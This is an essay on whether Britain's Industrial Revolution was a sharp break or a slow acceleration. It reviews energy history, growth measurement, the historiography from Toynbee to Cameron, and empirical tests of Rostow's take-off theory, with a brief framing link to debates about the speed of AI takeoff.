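# Was the Industrial Revolution a sharp break or a slow acceleration?

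## What changed in Britain between 1600 and 1870, and what would count as a break

Historians conventionally date the Industrial Revolution, a period of change in British industry, from about 1760 to the 1830s. In those decades British manufacturers began to spin cotton by machine and to drive machinery by steam, and ironmasters learned to make wrought iron on a large scale with coal instead of charcoal. These changes were part of a longer one. In 1600 income per head in England was growing very slowly, if at all. By 1870 it had been rising for decades while the population also grew, which had rarely happened before.

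Economists and historians broadly agree on those two end points but disagree about how Britain got from one to the other. Those who see a break think growth changed within a few decades, while gradualists think it accelerated slowly over a century or more. Many gradualists also use the word "revolution", so the term doesn't show which view a writer holds.

AI forecasters care which reading is right because Britain is the standard example of an economy whose growth rate rose and stayed higher. If the rise took a few decades, that lends some support to the idea that an AI takeoff (the transition from today's AI to systems that transform research and the economy) could also be abrupt. If it took two centuries, it is some evidence for a slow takeoff.

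### From firewood to railways

In 1600, people in England got nearly all their energy from recently grown plants. They burned wood, ate crops, and fed hay and grain to the horses and oxen that did the heavy pulling. The land that grew these plants also supplied their timber, wool and leather. The historian Tony Wrigley called this kind of economy "organic", and *The organic economy* (Warde, 2024) explains why it kept people poor. Plants turn only about 0.1% of the sun's radiation into plant matter, which limited how many people, and how much work, a given area could support.

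Coal was already in use in 1600. Wrigley estimates, in figures published on the economics site VoxEU, that it supplied about 19% of all energy in England and Wales in 1600–09, half in 1700–09 and 92% in 1850–59. Warde thinks it had probably overtaken wood and peat as a fuel by the 1640s. At that stage coal provided only heat, for uses such as warming London houses and boiling salt pans. It could not drive machinery, and muscle still did most of the mechanical work.

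The famous inventions were spread over most of the eighteenth century. The timeline in CORE Econ's *The continuous technological revolution*, part of an economics textbook, starts with Abraham Darby's iron-smelting in 1709 and Thomas Newcomen's steam engine in 1712. The flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, followed in 1733, and James Hargreaves's spinning jenny in 1764. Richard Arkwright specified his spinning frame in 1769 and was running it by water power at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, according to The National Archives' *Richard Arkwright's specification for his spinning frame, 1769*. These inventions lowered prices. Harley (2013), in *British and European industrialization*, reports that by the early nineteenth century coarse cotton yarn cost about a third of what it had in the mid-eighteenth. In iron-making, Henry Cort's puddling furnace and rolling mill made it profitable to produce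 wrought iron with coke (baked coal) on a large scale.

Steam took longer to become useful. According to Shaw-Taylor and You's *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911*, Newcomen's engine delivered about 5 horsepower and turned only 0.5% of the heat in its coal into work. It could pump water but not drive machinery, so most of these engines stood at coal mines, where waste coal cost almost nothing. James Watt's separate condenser of 1765 cut fuel costs, and his gear of 1781 produced the smooth rotary motion that factories needed. Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine was small enough to move itself. In 1804 it pulled ten tons of iron and seventy men along a Welsh track at under three miles an hour, breaking some of the rails.

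The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Horses had been pulling coal waggons along wooden rails for two centuries by then, but the network now grew quickly. Ville (2004), in *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900*, counts 157 km of line in 1830, 9,797 km in 1850 and 21,558 km in 1871. By 1851 half the British population lived in towns. Harley dates the first clear appearance of modern economic growth to about this time, defining it as income and population both doubling within fifty to seventy years.

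### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP removes the effect of changing prices, so it stays the same if every price doubles and nothing else changes. GDP per head is real GDP divided by population, and is the usual measure of average income. CORE Econ's *History's hockey stick* points out that this measure leaves out free time and unpaid work at home, and that it would not change if one person took all the country's income.

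Nobody in 1700 collected such figures. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains how he and his colleagues estimated them from 1270 onwards, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. For arable farming, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield. They took yields from manorial accounts, and for later periods from inventories of dead farmers' goods and then from farm accounts. They based iron output on a reconstruction of which blast furnaces existed and when they were operating. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, and for 1492 to 1553, where records are missing, they inferred farm output from prices and wages. The work is careful, but a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two early growth rates may reflect these assumptions rather than a real change in the economy.

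Output can grow because a country uses more workers, machines and land, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second: it is output per unit of labour, capital and land taken together. Economists work it out as a remainder:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (*a* × growth of labour + *b* × growth of capital + *c* × growth of land)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are each input's share of production costs. Broadberry uses 60% for labour (a third of that for schooling), 20% for capital and 20% for land before the 1830s. Suppose output grows by 1% a year, labour by 0.8% and capital by 1%, with no new land. The inputs account for 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 points, and the remaining 0.32 is TFP growth. Broadberry repeats an old description of this remainder as "some sort of measure of our ignorance". It includes the effect of better technology and every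 error in the other numbers.

Small annual growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. Something that grows continuously at a rate *g* is *e*^(*gt*) times as large after *t* years, so it doubles in the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by *g*. (Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a close approximation.) At 0.3% a year income doubles in about 231 years, and at 1% in about 69. Over the 270 years from 1600 to 1870, the slower rate would make people a little more than twice as rich and the faster one nearly fifteen times as rich. Over a working life of forty years, a weaver's income would grow by 13% at the slower rate, which the weaver could easily miss, and by 49% at the faster one.

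### A higher level or a faster rate

Income per head can also rise without growth speeding up permanently, and medieval England is the best example. It was a Malthusian economy, in which population growth eventually absorbs gains in output, so income per head does not keep rising. The economist Jón Steinsson describes the pattern as movement up and down a fixed curve. From 1250 to 1300 the population grew and real wages fell. Plague then cut the population and wages rose, but they fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 wages and labour were both back to roughly their 1300 levels.

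The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed a third of the population within three years, leaving the survivors with more land and equipment each. In Broadberry's series, GDP per head climbs steeply until about 1400 and then levels off until about 1650. Income therefore settled at a higher level, but its lasting growth rate was no higher than before.

A small, lasting rise in the growth rate can matter far more than a one-time jump in income, even though the jump looks far more dramatic on a chart. Suppose two countries start with the same income, growing at 0.3% a year. One gets a windfall that raises its income by 20% overnight, after which growth returns to 0.3%. The other gets no windfall, but its growth rises to 1%. The second country catches up in about 26 years. After a century, its income is twice what it would have been at the old rate, while the first country's is still only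 20% higher.

This is why economists who study the period care so much about population. Growth that depends on a falling population must eventually stop. Broadberry takes his test from Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, who held that growth is modern, and can last, when population and income per head rise together.

### Four questions inside the word "sharp"

The question of whether the change was sharp combines four questions that need separate answers: when it began, how many years it took, how much of the economy it covered, and how large it was compared with earlier growth.

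Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600 and then began to grow at about 2% a decade. That change from no growth to some growth is itself a break, even though its early date, about 170 years before Arkwright's mill, seems to support the gradualists.

How long the change took depends on which change is measured. Warde puts the switch from wood to coal at about two centuries. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2014) puts the rise in the economy's efficiency growth at about fifty years, which he calls the blink of an eye "in terms of the long history of humanity". Fifty years is short compared with ten thousand years of farming, but it is also two generations, and it may not seem sudden to someone asking how much warning a society gets.

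Coverage, or how much of the economy changed, is a separate matter. An industry can be transformed within a single career and barely affect national growth. One that makes up 3% of output and grows by 10% a year adds 0.3 percentage points to the national rate. Harley's main objection to the traditional story is that cotton, iron and engineering were too small a part of the economy to support it.

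Size is probably the hardest of the four to pin down, although it looks the simplest. A rise in annual growth from 0.3% to 1% can be described as more than a tripling or as an increase of 0.7 percentage points. If the earlier rate was 0.1%, a rise to 1% is a tenfold increase. Two economists can therefore agree on every figure after 1800 and still disagree about the size of the break if their estimates of growth in 1650 differ.

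A made-up country shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of test. Its income per head starts at 100 in 1600, and its growth rate rises by 0.2 percentage points every half-century.

| Period | Growth per year | Income at end of period | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.0% | 100 | 0 |
| 1650–1700 | 0.2% | 111 | 11 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.4% | 135 | 24 |
| 1750–1800 | 0.6% | 182 | 47 |
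| 1800–1850 | 0.8% | 271 | 89 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0% | 446 | 175 |

The growth column changes gradually, but the last column shows that half of the gain over three centuries came in the final fifty years, so a plot of income would run nearly flat and then rise steeply. The year 1750 isn't a turning point, although averaging growth on either side of it can make it look like one. Growth is 0.2% a year before that date and 0.8% after it, so the doubling time drops from about 347 years to 87. Any other date near the middle would look like a turning point too, and a statistical procedure designed to find exactly one break will return a date even if there was no break.

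Coal use followed a somewhat similar pattern. Consumption per head in England roughly doubled every half-century from Elizabethan times to the 1850s, "a remarkably uniform rate" according to VoxEU's account. Yet about three-quarters of the increase in Wrigley's totals between the 1560s and the 1850s came after 1800–09.

### The two readings

Clark bases his case for a break on efficiency. He argues that efficiency growth was close to zero for most of history, then reached nearly 1% a year in England, seemingly within fifty years of 1800. In a second handbook chapter, *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2024) repeats the claim, giving 1860 as the date by which England had reached modern rates. He adds that the new efficiency attracted more capital, so income per head grew even more than efficiency did. On this view, a little growth in the seventeenth century is unimportant, because earlier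 societies also had good centuries but none had sustained technical progress. Wages offer some support. Harley, who is skeptical of a sharp break, notes that it was only after the first quarter of the nineteenth century that real wages rose while the population kept growing.

Gradualists start from total output. In the 1980s, economists recalculated British growth between about 1770 and 1840 and got a much lower figure than their predecessors. If Britain's income in 1840 is known, slower growth before then means that Britain was richer in 1770 than anyone had thought, so more of its growth must have come earlier. Harley looks for that earlier growth in well-developed markets and productive farming. Broadberry estimates that GDP per head grew by only 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, and thinks the real change was that bad years became fewer and milder, so Britain kept its gains.

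Some findings don't fully fit either account. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) find no trend growth in GDP per head before the 1660s, then two separate accelerations. In *The making of Industrial Britain*, Hardy (2016) describes the sudden and gradual accounts as schools of thought that go in and out of fashion, and observes that manufacturing could advance quickly in particular places while national averages rose slowly.

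Much of the disagreement, then, comes from people answering different questions among the four, but some of it is about the facts. According to a review of Clark's work in The New York Review of Books, the average English person was no better off in food, clothing and shelter in 1800 than in 1200. By Broadberry's account, Britain was substantially richer on the eve of the Industrial Revolution than in the Middle Ages. These claims conflict however "sharp" is defined, and a good part of the gap between them depends on how many days a year people worked. Clark assumes in his income series that the number stayed constant, while Broadberry argues that it rose over several centuries. If it did rise, annual income could have grown even if daily pay stayed the same.

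## How historians came to call it a revolution, and why some objected

The phrase "industrial revolution" came from French. In the 1820s and 1830s, French writers began to compare the arrival of spinning machines and steam engines with France's political revolutions of 1789 and 1830. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, finds that most of these early uses were little more than figures of speech, such as a *révolution industrielle* in the textile town of Rouen. The economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote in 1837 that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Two years later, the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it.

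Friedrich Engels used "industrial revolution" as the name of a historical event rather than as a figure of speech. He arrived in Manchester in 1842, aged 22, to work for his father's firm, already convinced that England was heading for a social revolution. In *The Condition of the Working Classes in England*, published in German in 1845, he claimed that the industrial revolution was as important for England as the political revolution had been for France. He had written a year earlier that its main effect was to create the proletariat, the class that lives by selling its labour. He described a feudal countryside of contented workers, which machines had suddenly destroyed. Coleman thinks he took much of this picture from other writers, especially Peter Gaskell and Thomas Carlyle.

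In English the phrase was still very rare. Coleman suggests that "revolution" reminded British readers of the violence in France, and that "industry" still usually meant hard work. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that foreign trade could sometimes bring about "a complete industrial revolution", but in later editions he changed this to "a sort of industrial revolution".

### What Toynbee thought had changed

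The phrase caught on in English through Arnold Toynbee, a young Oxford reformer whose *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* made it the name of a whole period. He gave the lectures at Balliol College in 1881–82 and died in 1883. The book, compiled from notes, appeared in 1884.

Toynbee held that the old industrial system lasted until 1760. He thought the essence of the change was that competition replaced the medieval regulations on producing and distributing wealth. Machines mattered too, and he dated the factory system to 1785, when Boulton and Watt built a steam engine for a cotton mill at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire and Arkwright's patent expired. But he cared most about what happened to people, and he called the period "as disastrous and as terrible as any through which a nation ever passed". Landowners enclosed common land and merged small farms into large ones, and rents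 at least doubled between 1790 and 1833. Farm labourers lost their common rights, and their wages fell as prices rose.

Toynbee's own population figures show a more gradual change than his language suggests. He estimated that the population never grew by more than 3% in a decade before 1751. It then grew by 6% in each of the next three decades, and by 9%, 11%, 14% and 18% in the four after that. The growth rate rose sixfold, but this took seventy years, and it never rose by more than four percentage points from one decade to the next. Enclosure fits his starting date of 1760 better, since it rose from about 11,000 acres a year between 1710 and 1760 to roughly 80,000 a year between 1760 and 1845. But some important inventions came before that date. Toynbee claimed that none of the great ones had arrived by 1760, yet he himself dated the smelting of iron with coal to the 1740s, and Newcomen's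 engines had been pumping water out of mines for decades by 1760.

The dramatic version spread anyway. *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, a guide for school students, quotes an 1896 textbook that called the change "sudden and violent". Coleman writes that by 1914 over half the tutorial classes of the Workers' Educational Association, which taught adults outside the universities, were studying economics and economic history. Many of these classes taught some form of Toynbee's account.

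### Other dates, from other evidence

John Clapham, a Cambridge economic historian, was the best-known early dissenter. His *Economic History of Modern Britain*, which began to appear in 1926, used censuses and official reports to describe the whole range of British work. It showed that around 1830 much of that work was still done in small workshops, in homes and on farms, and that mechanized cotton spinning was far from typical. Clapham rarely used the phrase "industrial revolution." He gives strong evidence of how far machinery had spread by a given date, but this doesn't show that change was slow in the trades that machinery had reached.

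John Nef, an American historian, argued that an early industrial revolution took place between 1540 and 1640, based largely on the growth of coal mining and of industries that burned coal. Nef (1943) thought few ideas in economic history were more misleading than the one that traces all the important problems of modern civilization to England between 1760 and 1832. Coal use per head was already rising in Elizabethan times. But Crafts and Mills find no trend growth in GDP per head before the 1660s, so the expansion Nef described doesn't seem to have raised average incomes for long, if at all.

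T. S. Ashton returned to the later dates in a short book of 1948, which helped to fix the conventional period of 1760 to 1830. He saw no revolution in technique or industrial structure in the sixty years before 1760, and he thought change quickened after 1782. He relied on output figures for particular goods, such as coal and printed cloth, many of which turned upwards at about that time. Some of that upturn may have been recovery from the American war, which was just ending.

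Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole then looked for the turning point in national income. In 1962 they reported that output per head began to rise after 1785 at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the century. The economist Walt Rostow had recently argued that Britain went through a "take-off" of about twenty years. By the early 1960s, historians had proposed starting dates from 1540 to 1785, but they had measured different things.

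### Cameron's case against the name

Rondo Cameron wanted historians to drop the phrase "Industrial Revolution" altogether. Cameron (1990) called it "a misnomer without scientific basis", a catchphrase popularized by Toynbee, whom he described as a naive young social reformer and no scholar. That description may be fair, but a phrase can have a poor origin and still be useful. Cameron also stressed that people at the time rarely wrote as if they were living through anything so dramatic. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, answers that nobody in the Roman Empire claimed to be living in classical antiquity, and that Cameron's own textbook has a chapter on medieval Europe.

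His more serious objections concern speed, scope and the comparison with political revolutions. He thought industrialization was so drawn out that it scarcely deserved to be called revolutionary. Katigbak's *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* lists slow and continuous improvement in machinery among his reasons. For example, more than a century separates Newcomen's steam engine from the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Mokyr agrees that the process was drawn out, but replies that practically any economic variable changed far faster between 1760 and 1830 than in any period since the Black Death.

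That reply works for population and cotton output, but it fails for average income if the economic historian Nicholas Crafts is right. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) reports Crafts's 1985 estimates that output per head grew by 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760 and by about 0.35% a year from 1760 to 1831. Nobody living at the time could have noticed such a small change. Cameron therefore has a good case on average income, but a weak one on much else.

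On scope, he complained that the changes were not only industrial, and hardly anyone disagrees. Toynbee gave farming as large a part as manufacturing. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, adds canals, turnpike roads, finance and better-connected markets. This is an objection to the word "industrial", and historians could answer it by choosing a broader adjective.

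The term would be harder to defend if most of industry had hardly changed, because then even "industrial" would claim too much. How much industry changed depended on the region. Mokyr cites the historian Marie Rowlands, who tries hard to find continuity in the West Midlands but still concludes that coal-fired blast furnaces, which arrived in 1766, transformed south Staffordshire within a generation. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, who defended the idea of an industrial revolution in the 1990s, also thought that national averages hid changes like this. Staffordshire is only one county, though, and its experience is compatible with slow national growth.

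Cameron is probably most persuasive on the comparison with political revolutions. The phrase began as that comparison, and it leads readers to expect a decisive moment and the fall of an old regime. British industrialization had no such moment. Mokyr admits that economic revolutions "do not have their Bastille Days or their Lenins". Still, English writers also used the word more loosely. Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the cotton trade in 1835, compared the textile inventions to the revolution that printing had made in literature. Readers who have printing in mind will expect deep change, but not that it happened in a single year.

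### A revolution defined by its consequences

Max Hartwell answered Cameron in 1990 with the line "There was an Industrial Revolution and it was British". He thought the question absurd, because anyone can see the difference between a factory and a farm, or between an industrial country and a poor agricultural one. That contrast shows that industrialization changed a great deal, but not how long the change took, since even obvious differences can develop gradually.

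David Landes defined the revolution by its technology. In *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), he described machines replacing human skill, and inanimate power replacing that of people and animals. By this definition, a revolution has happened once the new methods have displaced the old ones, even if that takes several generations.

Mokyr also argues that the technical progress of the Industrial Revolution moved society onto a permanently different path, whereas periods of growth before 1750 had given way to stagnation or decline. In the Netherlands, for example, the share of the population living in towns of at least 5,000 people rose from 24.7% in 1600 to 33.9% in 1700, according to Wrigley. The Dutch economy then stalled, and by 1800 the share had fallen to 29.5%. England's share in 1800 was 27.5%, so someone who knew only these figures could reasonably have expected England to stall next.

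If a revolution can be slow, as this defence allows, the name "Industrial Revolution" is no evidence that growth changed within a few decades. Permanence doesn't single out the years from 1760 to 1830. England never went back from coal to wood, so its switch to coal, which took about two centuries, would also count as a revolution. Permanence can also be seen only afterwards. Mokyr accepts that in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress of manufacturing would continue, and some economists of the time expected it to stop.

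### Did each generation see its own worries?

The historian David Cannadine argued in 1984 that historians' views of the period had reflected the economic concerns of their own time. Social surveys had made poverty a public issue, and until the 1920s historians stressed the human misery of industrialization. From the mid-1920s to the early 1950s, historians who had lived through war and slumps stressed booms and busts. The next generation saw rapid growth in the West and hoped for it in poor countries, so they treated Britain as the first case of "economic growth". After 1974, growth became harder to achieve and less attractive, and historians began to see the Industrial Revolution as slower and less spectacular.

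Some of these historians more or less acknowledged that the concerns of their own time influenced how they and their colleagues studied the past. Toynbee told his audience to pursue facts for their own sake, but with "a vivid sense of the problems of your own time". Deane, in *The first industrial revolution*, wrote of colleagues "looking at the past through development spectacles".

But the same worries could lead to opposite conclusions. Howe, in *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, describes how historians and economists argued about trade policy between 1890 and 1914. One camp claimed that protective tariffs had fostered British industry, and the other that industry had grown only once the government removed most of the old restrictions. A similar split appeared in the 1980s. Coleman observes that Margaret Thatcher's government and its supporters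 celebrated the Industrial Revolution as a triumph of enterprise while economic historians were arguing that growth had been slow. The dates don't fit neatly either, since Clapham and Nef both attacked the dramatic version decades before 1974.

Cannadine's argument explains why historians chose their subjects better than it explains what they found. Interest in economic development helps to explain why Deane and Cole set out to measure national growth. But other scholars overturned their result by using fuller data and different assumptions, and anyone can check those data and assumptions, whatever the mood of the time. Wrigley judged in 2002 that later research had, if anything, strengthened the doubts about a spurt in growth in the late eighteenth century.

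### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Much of the dispute over the name is about how to use the word "revolution" rather than about what happened. O'Brien describes British industrialization as an "unexceptional discontinuity" that unfolded in two long stages. Mokyr calls it a revolution but says it was drawn out. They could agree on every date and growth rate and still choose different words, because historians can't determine from new documents whether seventy years is sudden. Ashton distrusted the phrase "Industrial Revolution" but thought it so firmly established that offering a substitute would be pedantic.

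How much richer Britain became is a question of fact, and historians have already revised their estimates substantially. Wrigley calculates that Deane and Cole's figures imply a rise in output per head of 87% between 1760 and 1831, while Crafts's imply 29%. Crafts's figures also imply that the economy of 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed, so historians have more growth before 1760 to explain.

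Evidence can also show how many people already did industrial work before 1760, but Toynbee knew of only two estimates. A 1696 estimate gave 240,000 artisans and handicraftsmen in England, and a 1769 estimate gave three million people in manufacturing. He printed both but warned readers not to rely on either.

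## Rostow's claim of a twenty-year take-off and how it was tested

Walt Rostow, an American economic historian who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the most exact version of the argument that the Industrial Revolution was a sharp break. He named a starting date, a duration and a level of investment, all of which other economists could check. According to *Historical growth modelling*, in 1952 he defined "take-off" as an increase in the volume and productivity of investment that leads to a lasting rise in income per head. He developed the idea in a 1956 article, "The Take-Off into Self-Sustained Growth", and then in a short book subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*.

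### Five stages and three conditions

In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) placed every society in one of five stages. In the first stage, traditional society, output per head has a ceiling because people can't apply modern science regularly to production. A new crop or better irrigation may still raise output, and wars and plagues move living standards up and down. The next stage, the preconditions for take-off, began in western Europe in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, and Britain was the first country to complete it. Elsewhere this stage usually began when a more advanced foreign power intruded.

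The take-off comes next, when growth becomes the society's "normal condition". During the drive to maturity that follows, modern methods spread from a few industries to nearly the whole economy. Rostow thought countries took about sixty years to get from the start of take-off to maturity. In the last stage, high mass-consumption, ordinary families buy cars and household appliances.

Rostow set three conditions for the take-off. Investment had to rise from about 5% of national income to over 10%. One or more manufacturing industries, which he called leading sectors, had to grow fast enough to spur growth in others. And the country had to have, or quickly acquire, political and social institutions that could sustain this growth.

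Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783. He placed the French and American take-offs in the several decades before 1860, Germany's in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and Japan's in the last quarter. He dated Russia's and Canada's to the quarter-century or so before 1914. He thought India and China had begun theirs in the 1950s, so his book was also about what poor countries could expect in his own time.

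### The arithmetic of investment

Like Rostow, the economist Arthur Lewis stressed investment, writing in 1954 that a rise in the share of income saved and invested was the "central fact" of development. Boianovsky discusses both men in a study of "capital fundamentalism", the belief that investment is the main source of growth.

A simple calculation shows why the share seemed so important. Suppose a country needs £3.50 of buildings, machines and other capital for every £1 of yearly output. Each £3.50 it invests then adds £1 to what it can produce in a year, so:

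growth of output = share of income invested ÷ capital per unit of output

If the country invests 5% of its income, output grows by about 1.4% a year (5 ÷ 3.5). If it invests 10%, output grows by about 2.9%.

Britain's population was growing by roughly 1% a year in the 1790s. Subtracting that from the growth of total income leaves growth per head of about 0.4% a year with the lower rate of investment and 1.9% with the higher one. Doubling investment more than quadruples the growth of income per head. Income per head would then double in less than 40 years instead of about 160, a change people would have noticed if Britain had made it within twenty years.

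No modern estimate puts growth per head close to 1.9% a year in this period. Even Deane and Cole's figures for 1760 to 1831 imply only about 0.9% a year.

One reason may be that the formula overstates the effect of investment. It assumes that every extra pound of capital is as productive as the last, even if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Growth accounting, which separates the contribution of inputs from that of TFP, attributes only part of growth to capital. If capital has a weight of 40%, raising its growth rate by 1.4 percentage points adds less than 0.6 points to output growth at first. Rostow didn't think investment worked alone, and wrote that the immediate stimulus in Britain was mainly technological. But a doubling of investment was the part of his theory that economists could most easily look for in the records.

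### The meeting at Konstanz

The International Economic Association held a conference on the theory at Konstanz, in southern Germany, in 1960. Unusually, Rostow himself edited the proceedings, *The Economics of Take-Off into Sustained Growth* (1963), although the conference assessed his own theory. Rosovsky (1965), in *The Take-Off into Sustained Controversy*, wrote that "as a book it doesn't add-up to much".

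Kuznets, the pioneer of national accounting, was probably the critic best placed to judge the numbers. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) compared the theory with long-run figures for several countries and did not find the sudden jumps it required. He disputed the claim that the share of output going into new capital rose abruptly and on schedule, but he accepted that investment mattered. His own list of what distinguishes modern growth includes a rise in that share, along with sustained growth in income per head and the movement of people into industry and towns.

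In *The Take-off in Britain*, Deane and Habakkuk (1963) were more favourable to Rostow's view of how quickly Britain changed. They traced some of the changes back to earlier centuries but wrote that the crucial transformation had happened fairly quickly, "certainly within the century between 1750 and 1850" and probably in much less time. That is consistent with a take-off of a few decades, but also with a change lasting seventy years.

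Deane's own investment figures, compiled with Cole, gave less support to Rostow's theory. Cottrell, writing on the finance of industrialization, reports that they estimated investment at about 5% of British national income before the 1780s and only 7% by the 1800s. It reached 9–10% in the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s. By the formula above, a rise from 5% to 7% adds less than 0.6 percentage points to growth. Yet Deane and Cole also reported a spurt in output per head after 1785. So in their account, output growth picked up at about the time Rostow said, but without the doubling of investment he thought it needed.

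Germany's figures come closer to the theory but don't fit it well either. Cottrell cites research that puts investment at about 8.5% of national income in the 1850s and 13.5% in the early 1870s. The timing matches Rostow's date for Germany, but the share was already far above 5% at the start, and part of the rise came from an unusually strong boom.

### British investment, decade by decade

Later economists had better data. In *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021) compare their own estimates of domestic investment as a percentage of GDP with those of the economic historians Charles Feinstein (1978) and Nicholas Crafts (1985).

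| Decade | Broadberry and de Pleijt | Crafts | Feinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1770s | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 1780s | 4.8 | 7.0 | 12 |
| 1790s | 7.0 | 7.9 | 13 |
| 1800s | 6.3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1810s | 5.7 | 11.2 | 11 |
| 1820s | 4.9 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 1830s | 7.5 | – | 12 |
| 1840s | 10.5 | – | 12 |
| 1850s | 9.7 | – | 10 |
| 1860s | 10.2 | – | – |

Rostow's twenty years run from the 1780s to the 1800s, and the investment share doesn't double over that period in any of the three columns. Feinstein's share falls from 12% to 11%, while Crafts's rises from 7.0% to 8.5% and Broadberry and de Pleijt's from 4.8% to 6.3%.

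Feinstein and Crafts used the same investment figures but disagree about investment's share of GDP in the 1760s, because Crafts used a different GDP series. His series grows more slowly, which implies a larger economy in the early decades, so the same investment was a smaller share of it. Crafts is best known for weakening the case for a spurt in output, but his revision made the rise in the investment share much steeper. On his figures the share nearly tripled between the 1760s and the 1820s, while on Feinstein's it rose by half.

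The newest estimates show investment rising from 4.9% of GDP in the 1820s to 10.5% in the 1840s, when companies were building railways across the country. This is almost exactly the twenty-year doubling Rostow described, but it came roughly four decades later than he claimed. Broadberry and de Pleijt still call the rise much more gradual than he suggested, and over the whole century they are right. Investment was a much smaller share of GDP in the 1820s than in the 1790s, so measuring from the 1820s makes the later rise look more dramatic.

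Their growth accounts also suggest that capital became more important late. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, output per worker grew by 0.34% a year, and extra fixed capital per worker (excluding houses) explains only 0.08 percentage points of that. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, output per worker grew by 1.11% a year, and extra capital explains 0.68 points. A broader measure of capital that includes houses and stocks of goods explains about half. Rostow's idea of growth driven by investment therefore fits the railway age better than the early cotton mills.

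All these figures are rough, despite their decimal places. Few records of what manufacturers spent on buildings and machines survive, so Feinstein assumed that this spending was proportional to the increase in industrial output, and Broadberry and de Pleijt did the same. This method makes estimated manufacturing investment rise whenever output growth speeds up, so the estimates can't show that investment rose first. They also include spending to replace worn-out assets. Excluding it would lower the investment shares and make Rostow's 10% even harder to find.

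### Could anything have refuted the theory?

Kuznets also objected that Rostow had defined the stages too loosely to test. He regretted that Rostow never spelled out the features that separate modern growth from traditional growth. Without a clear account of these features, two historians could put the same country in different stages, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Rostow's treatment of investment shows how hard his theory is to test. He allowed that a country which had to build costly railways or ports early might invest more than 5% of its income before take-off, and he gave Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 as examples. This is sensible, but it means that a high early rate of investment doesn't count against the theory, since a defender can assign it to the preconditions stage. He also let the length of take-off vary, giving Britain two decades but France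 and the United States "several". It is therefore hard to say what evidence from France would have counted against him. His claim about Britain was easier to refute because he had tied it to particular years.

Rostow replied that his critics should have examined the leading sectors, where a take-off begins, because national totals hide them. Even before the conference, his 1960 book had called for a theory of production that followed each industry separately. It included the hypothesis that every industry normally slows after an early burst of growth. On this view, overall growth continues because new industries take over as old ones slow.

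He had a point, because cotton was growing very quickly while it was still too small to move the national average much. But this reply weakens his original claim, which was about the whole economy. His investment condition was about national income, and he said growth had become normal for the whole society. Mokyr classes Rostow with Deane and Cole among the writers who define the Industrial Revolution by national totals. If a take-off can happen in a few industries without showing in those totals, the claim is only about cotton and iron, and few gradualists would dispute that these grew fast.

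### Looking for take-offs in other countries

The idea of a take-off returned in 2005, when several governments and international bodies called for a "big push" of foreign aid to lift poor countries into rapid growth. William Easterly, a critic of such plans, responded by searching the historical record for take-offs.

Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 50s*, set his test for a take-off in advance. Growth in income per head had to be between −0.5% and 0.5% a year in one period, exceed 1.5% in the next, and stay above 1.5% afterwards. When he applied this test to Angus Maddison's long-run income estimates for twenty rich countries, only Japan passed. Its growth rose from 0.2% a year in 1820–1870 to 1.5% in 1870–1913 and kept rising. Median growth across the rich countries rose in steps, from 0.2% a year before 1820 to 0.8% in 1820–1870, 1.3% in 1870–1913 and 1.6% in 1913–1960.

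Britain failed, but not by much. Its growth went from 0.3% a year in 1700–1820 to 1.3% in 1820–1870, then slipped to 1.0%. A slightly lower bar would have let it through the first step. The periods are also too long to test Rostow's British dates. A take-off between 1783 and 1803 would fall inside a period of 120 years, most of it before the take-off began, and averaging would blur it. Easterly's result is much better evidence against abrupt take-offs in general than against one in Britain in particular. (Trend-break tests on yearly data don't have this problem.)

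Five of 44 developing countries passed the test. When Easterly allowed growth of up to 1% beforehand but required at least 2% afterwards, China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam also passed. Even these take-offs didn't coincide with higher investment, the link that mattered most to Rostow, or with more aid or spending on education.

Short bursts of growth are far more common. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik, who did not require the new rate to last indefinitely, found more than eighty accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. It seems that many countries can suddenly start growing faster, but few sustain the new rate.

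### What the tests rejected

The evidence contradicts Rostow's claim that British investment doubled from about 5% to 10% of income in the twenty years after 1783. None of the estimates, from Deane and Cole's to the most recent, shows such a rise.

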